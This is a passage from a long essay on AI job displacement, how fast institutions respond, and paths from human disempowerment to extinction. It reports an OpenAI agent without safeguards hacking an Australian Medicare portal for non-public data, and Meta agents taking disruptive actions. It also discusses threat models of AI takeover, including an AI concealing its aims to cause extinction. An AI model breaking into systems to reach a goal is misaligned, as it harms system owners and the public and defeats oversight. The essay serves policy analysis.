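We would expect a fall like this if AI were taking over office tasks, because a company that needs fewer junior analysts can stop recruiting them. But the fall could also have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The most convincing test would compare similar jobs that differ mainly in how much of the work AI can do, and check whether hiring fell further where employers had adopted it.

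Employers' attempts to replace people can also fail. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Meta planned to reorganise itself around AI and cut some teams by 60 per cent, but abandoned the effort. Its AI agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". An agent that does separate tasks well may still be a poor replacement for the team that used to do them.

AI use at work is uneven too. Many employees use it only occasionally, and it is more common in technology firms than in most other industries. Slow adoption would not show that jobs are safe, because a company that uses AI very little can still hire fewer people if it expects to need fewer later. Surveys of adoption are also easy to misread. A survey that counts businesses gives a small bakery the same weight as a bank with 100,000 employees, and one that counts users may include an employee who asks a chatbot one question a year. Neither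 count shows whether AI helped someone do a job or made the next hire unnecessary.

If the change appears first in hiring, people with secure jobs may not notice it for years. It hurts people trying to start a career, and may later hurt their employers too. Junior lawyers learn to recognise a bad contract by drafting many contracts under supervision. If AI does the drafting and firms stop hiring juniors, fewer people will later have the experience to check its drafts.

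## How fast institutions have adapted so far

Retraining schemes, income support and reserved jobs protect people only if employers, schools and legislatures set them up in time. Ogburn estimated that American workers' compensation came about half a century late. Other responses have taken from a few days to several decades, and the same case can look fast or slow depending on when the count starts.

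### Electricity in factories

In 1882 Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share did not reach half until around 1920, almost forty years after the first stations opened.

Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, so they gained little. They gained far more by giving each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the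 others. But this meant designing a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money. Much of the benefit came in the 1920s, when productivity in American manufacturing rose unusually fast. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

The case supports the view that the pace of change depends more on reorganisation than on invention. It is weaker evidence that AI will need forty years, because an insurance company can reorganise its office work without putting up a new building. It also concerns how long owners took to profit from a technology, and workers may wait a different length of time for protection.

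### Wages in early industrial Britain

According to Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009), output per British worker rose by about 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only about 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Other historians, such as Gregory Clark, estimate that wages began to rise sooner. Some workers did much worse than average. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell by more than half in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, and power looms later took over most of their work.

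The British Parliament responded slowly to industrialization. Richard Arkwright founded his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. A law of 1802 limited apprentices' hours but left enforcement to locally appointed visitors, and it achieved little. In 1833, 62 years after Cromford, Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills and created professional factory inspectors. Many working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867.

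Parliament acted much faster against the workers than it did on factory conditions. The Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, and by the spring of 1812 Parliament had made this punishable by death. So the delay over factory conditions had less to do with how fast a legislature can work than with whom Parliament represented.

The reforms may not have ended the wage stagnation either. Allen thinks wages recovered mainly because owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can also recover once people have built enough machines. Faster action by Parliament might not have raised wages much, but it could have spared many children long days in the mills.

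### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is a common example of countries acting in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. Governments agreed on the protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

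The treaty came 13 years after the chemists' warning. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but factories around the world kept making the gases. CFCs last for decades in the air, and a UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

The treaty was easier to agree on than most. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. They could expect to sell the replacements, so a ban did not threaten their whole business. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. The first version required only a 50% cut in CFCs, but it let governments tighten the limits as evidence and substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed to a full phase-out. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty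 again in 2016.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, on 1 August 2024. If AI time horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, they grew about fiftyfold in that time. At the late-2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 2,000-fold before a law that took equally long entered into force.

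Many of the law's duties came later still. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, because the technical standards were late, the Commission proposed postponing these duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The rules on screening applicants could then take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

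AI changed a great deal while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Negotiators added such rules before they finished, so the slow process at least gave them time to correct the omission.

Counting doublings also overstates how outdated a law becomes. A ban on social scoring means the same thing whether the system has a time horizon of a minute or a month. Workers' compensation covers injuries from machines invented after 1915 because it pays for the injury whatever the cause. Rules that depend on a technical property become outdated much faster. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Better methods can make that threshold less useful, but the Commission can change it without passing a new law.

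### Replacing the internet's encryption

Encryption keeps messages and payments secret with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of the most widely used of these problems, so NIST, the American standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016. It published the first *post-quantum* standards in 2024.

Governments planned to make the switch slowly. A 2022 memorandum set 2035 as the US government's target. The Hacker News (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 22 June setting earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems: the end of 2030 for agreeing on secret keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent something. National security systems had a separate timetable.

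In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the encryption that internet traffic depends on. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, and the post-quantum standards do not share them. Both companies told the US government before making the disclosure. They also moved their own switch to the post-quantum standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

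Three days before that statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised those who run national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) still gives 2030 as the federal deadline. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, but that rule predates the NSA's advice. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued with seven other large technology companies, supports moving as soon as possible but gives no date.

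The companies can move quickly because NIST had spent eight years preparing for quantum computers, and that work also helps against weaknesses that AI found. This is strong evidence for preparing defences before anyone knows exactly when or how an attack will come. The new standards may also need to be replaced. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them but did not find a practical way to break them. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

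Two AI companies can move much faster than a water utility with old equipment that nobody can update. One security executive told Otto that organisations short of money and staff would struggle most. Even organisations that finish early cannot protect everything, because spies may already have copied encrypted data that they hope to read later.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, had been researching medical spending and hacked the portal because it had failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government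 released in November.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where the public reports security problems. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

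The news therefore took 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, but *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

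Once the agency's staff had read the warning, they confirmed the flaw in four days, including a weekend. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, but its planned AI safety legislation is not due until 2027. A duty to report such breaches within days could remove much of the delay, but only after a company knew what its agent had done, which may have taken OpenAI as long as 54 days.

### Robotaxis on the freeway

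California stopped a dangerous use of AI within days. In November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the state barred Waymo from the freeways that same week, in an order that took effect on 11 November.

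The DMV's order looks slower when counted from the first warning. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides that month and resumed them in late July after updating its software. The company and the regulator had responded to the first incidents, but the remedy failed, and road workers faced the same danger again in the autumn. Waymo says the latest construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

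The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could act quickly because Waymo already needed its permits, so the department did not have to pass a law or prove harm in court. A California State Assembly paper notes that another company, Cruise, had earlier lost its permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a human operator. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that give the department more data and stronger enforcement powers, and that require driverless cars to leave areas that emergency services have closed.

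Waymo could also obey the order with little disruption. It could keep running on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets, though passengers faced longer journeys. To return to the freeways, it must show that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely.

### What the fast cases have in common

The delays in the table start from different kinds of events, so they are only roughly comparable. Counting from the first warnings would make the delays for the Montreal Protocol and the Waymo order longer.

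| Response | Delay | Existing regulator | Visible harm | Few actors | Ready substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory inspectors | 62 years from the opening of Arkwright's mill | No | Yes | No | No |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 months from the report on Antarctic ozone | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 months | Partly | Some | Few developers, many users | For some uses |
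| New encryption at Anthropic and OpenAI | About 7 months after the announcement, if on time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation of the Medicare flaw | 88 days from the breach | Yes | Not until OpenAI reported it | Yes | Yes, a repair |
| Waymo freeway order | Days from the November incidents | Yes | Visible danger | Yes | Yes |

These few well-known cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how much each condition matters. They do suggest that visible harm is not enough to make institutions act quickly. Anyone could see small children going into the mills, but Parliament took decades to send inspectors. The AI companies, by contrast, are replacing their encryption before the public has suffered any known harm. It seems to help most when somebody already has the authority to act and can offer an acceptable alternative.

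General displacement meets few of these conditions. No agency licenses employers to replace workers with machines, as the DMV licenses driverless cars. The harm is hard to see when the lost jobs are ones that companies never advertise. A few companies build the best AI systems, so a government could regulate them as the Montreal Protocol restricted chemical producers. But millions of employers decide how to use the systems, and each may make only a small change.

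Governments can replace lost wages quickly. On 20 March 2020, as Covid spread, the British government announced that it would pay 80 per cent of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Employers could claim from 20 April. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs before it closed in September 2021. The tax office could run it because it already had payroll records for nearly every employee.

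The government's pandemic payments are the best evidence that institutions could cope with a sudden wave of job losses. But the pandemic struck everyone at once, and the government expected most people to go back to work and pay taxes again. If machines replaced people permanently, the payments would have to continue, and more of the money would have to come from the machines' owners. And if people lost their jobs gradually, there might never be a month alarming enough to make a government act.

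### Using AI to speed up government

Governments could also use AI to work faster. In late 2024 Britain gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that staff saved time on some tasks, but found no robust evidence that this had made the department more productive. People may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on work that makes little difference to the public.

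AI has done better at specific tasks that involve a lot of reading. The British government built a tool called Consult, which sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. A team of officials could easily spend weeks on the same work.

Agencies can also draft rules faster. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for review in 30 days. The public would still need time to comment, and a badly drafted safety rule could lead to injuries or years of litigation.

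Much of the delay in the cases above would have remained even if AI had done all the reading and writing. If that work had taken up 30 per cent of the 40 months that the AI Act needed, and AI had done it instantly, the law would still have taken 28 months, or nearly eight doublings at the late-2026 rate instead of eleven. In the Medicare case, software could have read OpenAI's email at 2.42 in the morning and woken somebody up, which would have saved a day and a half out of 92 days. AI could probably help more with replacing encryption, because engineers have to find old algorithms in huge amounts of code and a computer can test many of the changes.

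People outside government can use the same AI tools to slow it down. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to help residents write objections to planning applications, which gives officials more to read. If both sides use AI, the number of documents may grow as fast as the government's ability to process them.

Legislatures can save time by deciding in advance who may act and when. California's regulator could restrict Waymo's permit without a new law, and governments could tighten the limits on CFCs without negotiating a new treaty. But regulators can use such powers carelessly or on behalf of the companies they supervise, so courts and elected politicians need to be able to overrule them, which also takes time.

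## How loss of status differs from extinction

The argument's third premise is that people who lose their roles lose their influence or their existence. These two losses need very different evidence. If buses drive themselves, bus drivers will lose their jobs, but that is little reason to expect humans to go extinct.

### From lost jobs to extinction

The table orders the possible losses by severity, with the closest example of each from the past.

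| Outcome | What people lose | What they keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of particular jobs | Work that machines do better or more cheaply | Other work | People who did calculations by hand for a living |
| Loss of standing | Respect and authority | Income and legal rights | Catholic priests where the Church has lost influence |
| Relative disempowerment | Their share of influence over what happens | Wealth, which may even grow | English landed aristocrats after the Industrial Revolution |
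| Absolute disempowerment | The means to secure basic needs | Their lives, if they are lucky | Farm labourers in Bengal in 1943 |
| Extinction | Everything | Nothing | Neanderthals |

Job loss, loss of political rights and extinction need not happen in sequence. An engineered disease could kill everyone while most people still had jobs, and most workers who lost a trade to machines did not later lose their political rights.

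Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment* from *absolute disempowerment*. In the relative version, people keep or increase their wealth but lose their share of influence. In the absolute version, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, people might live well on dividends or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what to build. Crime might fall and public services improve. Voters would still elect politicians, but the politicians would rely on AI to draft new laws and interpret existing ones.

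Kulveit and colleagues compare this loss of status with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Modern tools and digital media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Wealth does not guarantee influence. English landowners entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, although many of their families stayed rich for generations.

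In the absolute version, people go short of food, housing or energy even though the economy may be richer than ever. Machines might outbid them for land and fuel, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

People starved in a similar way in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and buyers there bid up the price of rice beyond what farm labourers and fishermen could pay, although the labourers had not become less productive. Other scholars think the shortage was worse than Sen believed, but few deny that prices determined who starved.

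### How people could get richer and lose control

A falling share does not mean a falling standard of living. Suppose that people direct 99 per cent of the world's output, in the sense that they decide what it is for, and machines direct 1 per cent. Human-directed output grows by 2 per cent a year and machine-directed output by 30 per cent. The ratio of machine-directed to human-directed output then grows by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.27, every year. To go from 1:99 to 99:1, it has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes:

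ln 9,801 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 38 years

| Year | Human-directed output | Machine-directed output | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 121 | 14 | 10% |
| 19 | 144 | 146 | 50% |
| 30 | 179 | 2,620 | 94% |
| 38 | 210 | 21,372 | 99% |

After 38 years, human-directed output would have more than doubled. If the population stayed the same, people would on average be twice as rich as at the start, yet they would direct only a hundredth of the economy's output. People could not detect this from household incomes, which would rise by the same 2 per cent every year.

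The example assumes that machines can expand without taking anything people need, which becomes harder to believe as the economy grows. Total output in year 38 is about 216 times its starting level. If each unit of output still took as much energy as it does now, the economy would give off enough heat to warm the planet about twice as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide, unless the energy came from sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. The human column could not keep rising unless the machines became far more efficient or moved into space.

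### Catastrophe without extinction

The phrase "existential risk", often used in writing on AI, covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or permanently lose most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Extinction is one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe. Civilisation could also permanently collapse or stop advancing. It could reach the highest level of technology but make terrible use of it, which Bostrom calls *flawed realisation*. Or it could use that technology well at first and ruin its prospects later.

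By this definition, relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and everyone grew richer, as Kulveit and colleagues claim. If people could never again direct most of the world's resources, and machines used those resources for something worthless, most of the future's potential value would be lost. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe therefore doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance that everyone will be killed.

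The definition also leaves out something most people would call extinction. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*. He thinks it could be very desirable for people to change themselves so much that they became another species. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), likewise argues that the end of the species is the wrong test. She thinks it need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if other intelligent beings with an equal capacity for happiness took over from people.

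This makes the definition useful for comparing possible futures but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether their grandchildren will be alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids the problem by defining extinction as the death of every member of *Homo sapiens* and treating irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes.

Extinction differs from even the worst loss of status because it leaves nobody to reverse it. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a billion years.

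A loss of power can be permanent too, but people living through it could not be sure of that. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that uses AI to take over the world. An observer soon afterwards might be nearly certain that the dictatorship would last forever, yet it could still fall. People who have lost their influence therefore have a reason to keep trying to regain it.

### What would have to be added

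Nobody dies merely because a machine does their job. Obsolescence would end in extinction only if machines took something people need to live, the law stopped protecting people, people stopped having enough children, or somebody or something killed them.

Land is the clearest example of a resource that people need and machines could also use. In the bidding war that Moravec predicted, people who owned land would get richer, while people who rented it or bought food grown on it would get poorer. A government could protect them by reserving enough farmland, since crops occupy only about 12 per cent of the world's land. So bidding alone could make many people destitute, but the machines would also have to overcome property rights and governments to starve everyone.

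*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal entity called an A-corp for AI agents, predicts that this protection will hold. It says that AI may come to control much of the economy, but that governments can redistribute income and people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. This is a good answer if governments keep enforcing the law, but legal rights have failed people when governments did not. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later, American soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

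People could also die out by having too few children, for example if most came to prefer AI companions to human partners. This would be slow. If women everywhere had one child on average, about half the number needed to keep a population steady, each generation would be roughly half the size of the one before. A population of 8 billion would take about 21 generations, or nearly 600 years, to fall to 5,000.

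A population decline caused by low birth rates would also tend to reverse itself. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of technology, have such large families that their numbers double about every twenty years. If most other people stopped having children, groups like the Amish would make up a growing share of the population and the birth rate would rise again. Low birth rates could greatly reduce the number of people, but they would cause extinction only if they persisted in every group for centuries.

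### Killing everyone

Deliberate killing would be faster but much harder than it sounds. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND and two colleagues studied whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found extinction would be very difficult to cause, though not impossible, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

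Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems needed, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after society had collapsed. None of their scenarios could happen by accident.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI would have no need to hurry. Once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan. This is a strong answer to the point about scattered survivors, who could hide from a disease for a few years but not from a permanent and much more powerful enemy. However, the reply doesn't explain how the AI would gain that control.

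Vermeer's conclusion that extinction could not be an accident also covers only the three threats his team examined. People have wiped out many species without intending to, mostly by clearing land, hunting and introducing other animals. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks machines could do something similar to people. In 2024 he estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AI and then die out through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

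Critch's figure is a personal judgement, not a calculated result, and his dates leave very little time for what would have to happen. Machines would have to mine, manufacture, generate power and repair themselves without human help, and people would have to fail to stop them as the air, water or soil became unfit for human life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step of this kind needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't show that it would kill everyone.

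### When one competitor excludes another

Ecologists have a simple model of when competition leads to extinction. In the *Lotka–Volterra competition model*, two populations use some of the same resources, and each grows more slowly as those resources run short. If *P* is the number of people and *M* the number of machines, the equations are:

growth of *P* = *r*ₚ*P* × [1 − (*P* + *aM*) ÷ *K*ₚ]

growth of *M* = *r*ₘ*M* × [1 − (*M* + *bP*) ÷ *K*ₘ]

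Here *r* is how fast each population grows when resources are plentiful, and *K* is how many individuals the environment could support without the other population. *a* measures how much one machine reduces the room for people, compared with one additional person, and *b* measures how much one person reduces the room for machines.

People can survive alongside a full population of machines if *a* × *K*ₘ is less than *K*ₚ. Machines can survive alongside a full population of people if *b* × *K*ₚ is less than *K*ₘ. If both conditions hold, both populations persist. If only one holds, the population that meets its condition drives out the other. If neither holds, the population with a big enough head start usually wins. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) gives these results for populations measured on a common scale, so that each *K* equals 1. According to *Individual-based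 model for coevolving competing populations*, two species can coexist when members of each compete more strongly with their own kind than with the other.

With *K*ₚ set at 100, the model gives these results:

| *K*ₘ | *a* | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 72 people and 93 machines |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 22 people and 98 machines |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.1 | People die out |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 50 people and 995 machines |
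| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | People die out |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | A big enough head start decides |

The growth rates do not appear in the conditions for survival. If machines multiplied a thousand times faster than people, they would reach their final number sooner, but people would still persist wherever the first statement was true. Faster growth could change the winner only in the last row, where neither population can live with the other. Extinction therefore depends less on the speed gap than on how many machines there are and how much they take from people.

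Even a small overlap in resource needs can be deadly to people if there are enough machines. When *a* is 0.3, people do well beside 100 machines but die out beside 1,000. A machine economy that used only a little farmland or fresh water per machine could still leave people with none if it grew large enough.

Real people and machines differ from the populations in the model in ways that mostly favour people. Machines don't eat, and they can work in deserts or in space, so they need not compete with people as closely as two species of grazing animal do. At present they also help people grow food, and they cannot keep running without people to supply and repair them. Above all, people can change *a*, for example by lowering it with a law that keeps data centres off farmland. But the equations leave out fighting, which could make matters much worse. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition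 With Strategic Aggression* (2020) adds losses from open hostility to those from competition for food.

### Neanderthals, chimpanzees and colonised peoples

Neanderthals are the best human example of a population being replaced by another. They hunted many of the same animals as modern humans, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers each contributed.

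Neanderthals could have died out without a massacre. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 5 per cent each generation falls to a single person in about 180 generations, or 5,000 years. Neanderthals did not vanish completely, though, because they had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Machines could not absorb people in this way, but eight billion people are also far harder to replace than a few thousand scattered bands.

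Chimpanzees show what can happen to a species that a cleverer one does not need. There may have been a million of them in 1900, and estimates today range from about 170,000 to 300,000. Few people wanted them extinct, but farmers and loggers cleared their forests, hunters killed them for meat, and human diseases spread among them. The survivors depend on parks and laws that people created, and have little influence over their own future.

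The comparison with chimpanzees is alarming, but chimpanzees never had a chance to decide what human beings would want and, like the horses that tractors replaced, they cannot own property or vote. People have these powers now, and losing them would put people in a position much more like the chimpanzees', which is the outcome they have to avoid.

The history of colonised peoples is a closer match, because they had laws, armies and property and lost control of them. Their fates also varied widely. Bostrom notes in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, that genocide annihilated several American Indian nations. When the British arrived in Tasmania in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. By the mid-1830s, disease, killing and abduction had left only a few hundred, although their descendants live in Tasmania today. In India, by contrast, the population grew from about 250 million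 in 1871 to about 390 million in 1941 under British rule, despite terrible famines.

The historian Patrick Wolfe explained much of this difference by what the colonisers wanted. In India they wanted taxes, trade and soldiers, all of which required Indians, while in Tasmania they wanted land for sheep, and the people living on it were in the way. Because the British depended on them, Indians could also help win independence in 1947 by refusing to work, pay or obey. If the pattern applied to machines, people would be in the greatest danger when machines no longer needed them and had a use for the land they lived on.

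But even people in that position have often survived and recovered. The Māori population of New Zealand fell from perhaps 100,000 in 1769 to about 42,000 in 1896, as settlers took most of the land. By 2023 it had grown to nearly 900,000. Māori fought the settlers, appealed to a treaty signed in 1840 and had their own seats in parliament from 1867. They also had enough in common with the settlers to marry them and to appeal to their religion and conscience. People could not count on any of this with machines unless they had built them to care about such appeals.

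### Whether obsolescence would be bad

Suppose machines took over the roles that gave people income, standing and influence, but everyone survived in comfort. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought people would find this humiliating. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being"), published in 1956, he described visiting an exhibition of machines in California with a friend in 1942. The friend lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that he was ashamed of his hands because they seemed clumsy and outdated beside such precise machines.

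Anders called this feeling *Promethean shame*, after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. People once took pride in what they had made, but now they compare themselves with it and feel inferior because they were born rather than manufactured. Anders also thought human imagination and feeling had fallen behind technology, a gap that resembles Ogburn's cultural lag but exists within each person. People could build a bomb that would kill hundreds of thousands, but nobody could picture or mourn so many deaths.

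One friend's embarrassment is not much evidence about humanity, and people do not always react to better machines this way. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, the philosopher John Danaher uses chess to argue that fears of obsolescence are weaker than they seem.

Danaher treats obsolescence as a mismatch between what people can do and what others demand of them. The people who once did calculations for scientists and armies became obsolete without getting worse at arithmetic, because computers raised the standard. Danaher doubts that human beings could become obsolete at everything, since they have no fixed set of purposes for machines to take over. They also value some activities for their own sake. A machine can play better chess than a person, but it can't enjoy the game for them or replace a friend they value for who that friend is.

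Losing to a machine may also hurt less than losing to another person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow worries that human enhancement would improve so fast that each generation would soon be outdated, leaving people to envy those who enhanced themselves later. Danaher replies that machines would affect everyone alike. He compares a factory that closes because nobody wants its product with one that dismisses half its workers for poor performance. Losing the job is painful in both cases, but the workers in the closed factory have less reason to resent one another.

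Danaher gives two reasons to welcome obsolescence. First, it could free people from demands they never chose, such as having to build a career to be respected. He quotes Madame de Lambert, an eighteenth-century French writer, who found that old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion". Second, societies that stopped judging people by their usefulness could enjoy the benefits of automation without its main drawback. Danaher imagines Albert, who trains for twenty years to become a surgeon, only for a much better surgical robot to appear. He accepts that this is bad for Albert, but thinks it would be less bad if Albert had grown up in a culture that offered other ways to live a good life.

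Some evidence suggests that culture matters in this way. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed people in Germany became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They still had no job, but nobody now expected them to have one. Joblessness might also stop feeling like failure if AI made it as normal as retirement.

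Danaher accepts Sparrow's point that people adjust more easily when standards change slowly, and warns that societies devoted to work may not adapt in time. A new culture would develop too slowly to help a surgeon like Albert.

### Depending on goodwill

A more serious problem is that people whom nobody needs depend on the goodwill of others. Danaher illustrates the advantages of being useless with the example of a man in Nazi Germany who is too old or unfit to fight, and so escapes pressure to take part in the regime's crimes. He admits that this works only if the society treats obsolete people humanely, which "could be a big if". The Nazi regime did not meet this condition. In 1940 and 1941 it murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in its T4 programme, partly because it considered them a useless expense.

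Most societies support people who can't work, through pensions for example. But the people who provide this support usually have ties to those who receive it, because they are their children or parents or because they expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have no such ties unless people built them to care, and the owners of machines might have fewer such ties than taxpayers do now.

Even if machines always treated people well, people might still not be free. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. By this standard, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and someone who lived in luxury because the machines happened to be generous would be in a similar position. Danaher's case for obsolescence is therefore much stronger for people who have lost their jobs but kept their vote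 than for people who have lost both. In earlier work, Danaher worried that automation could turn people into passive recipients of its benefits.

### Whether machine successors could be good

Some writers would accept the end of human rule, or even of human beings, if what came next was better. Moravec, who saw robots as humanity's offspring, wrote in *Robot* that people, like parents, should give robots every advantage and step aside when humans can no longer contribute.

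The most prominent recent defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, the training of machines by trial and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

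Sutton also thinks people should be proud of this. In his account, the universe began as dust, which formed stars. The stars made planets, where life arose. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but designed minds could understand and improve themselves, which he regards as the next great stage. He says people can choose whether to see these minds as humanity's offspring or as strangers. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged people to meet this next stage with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

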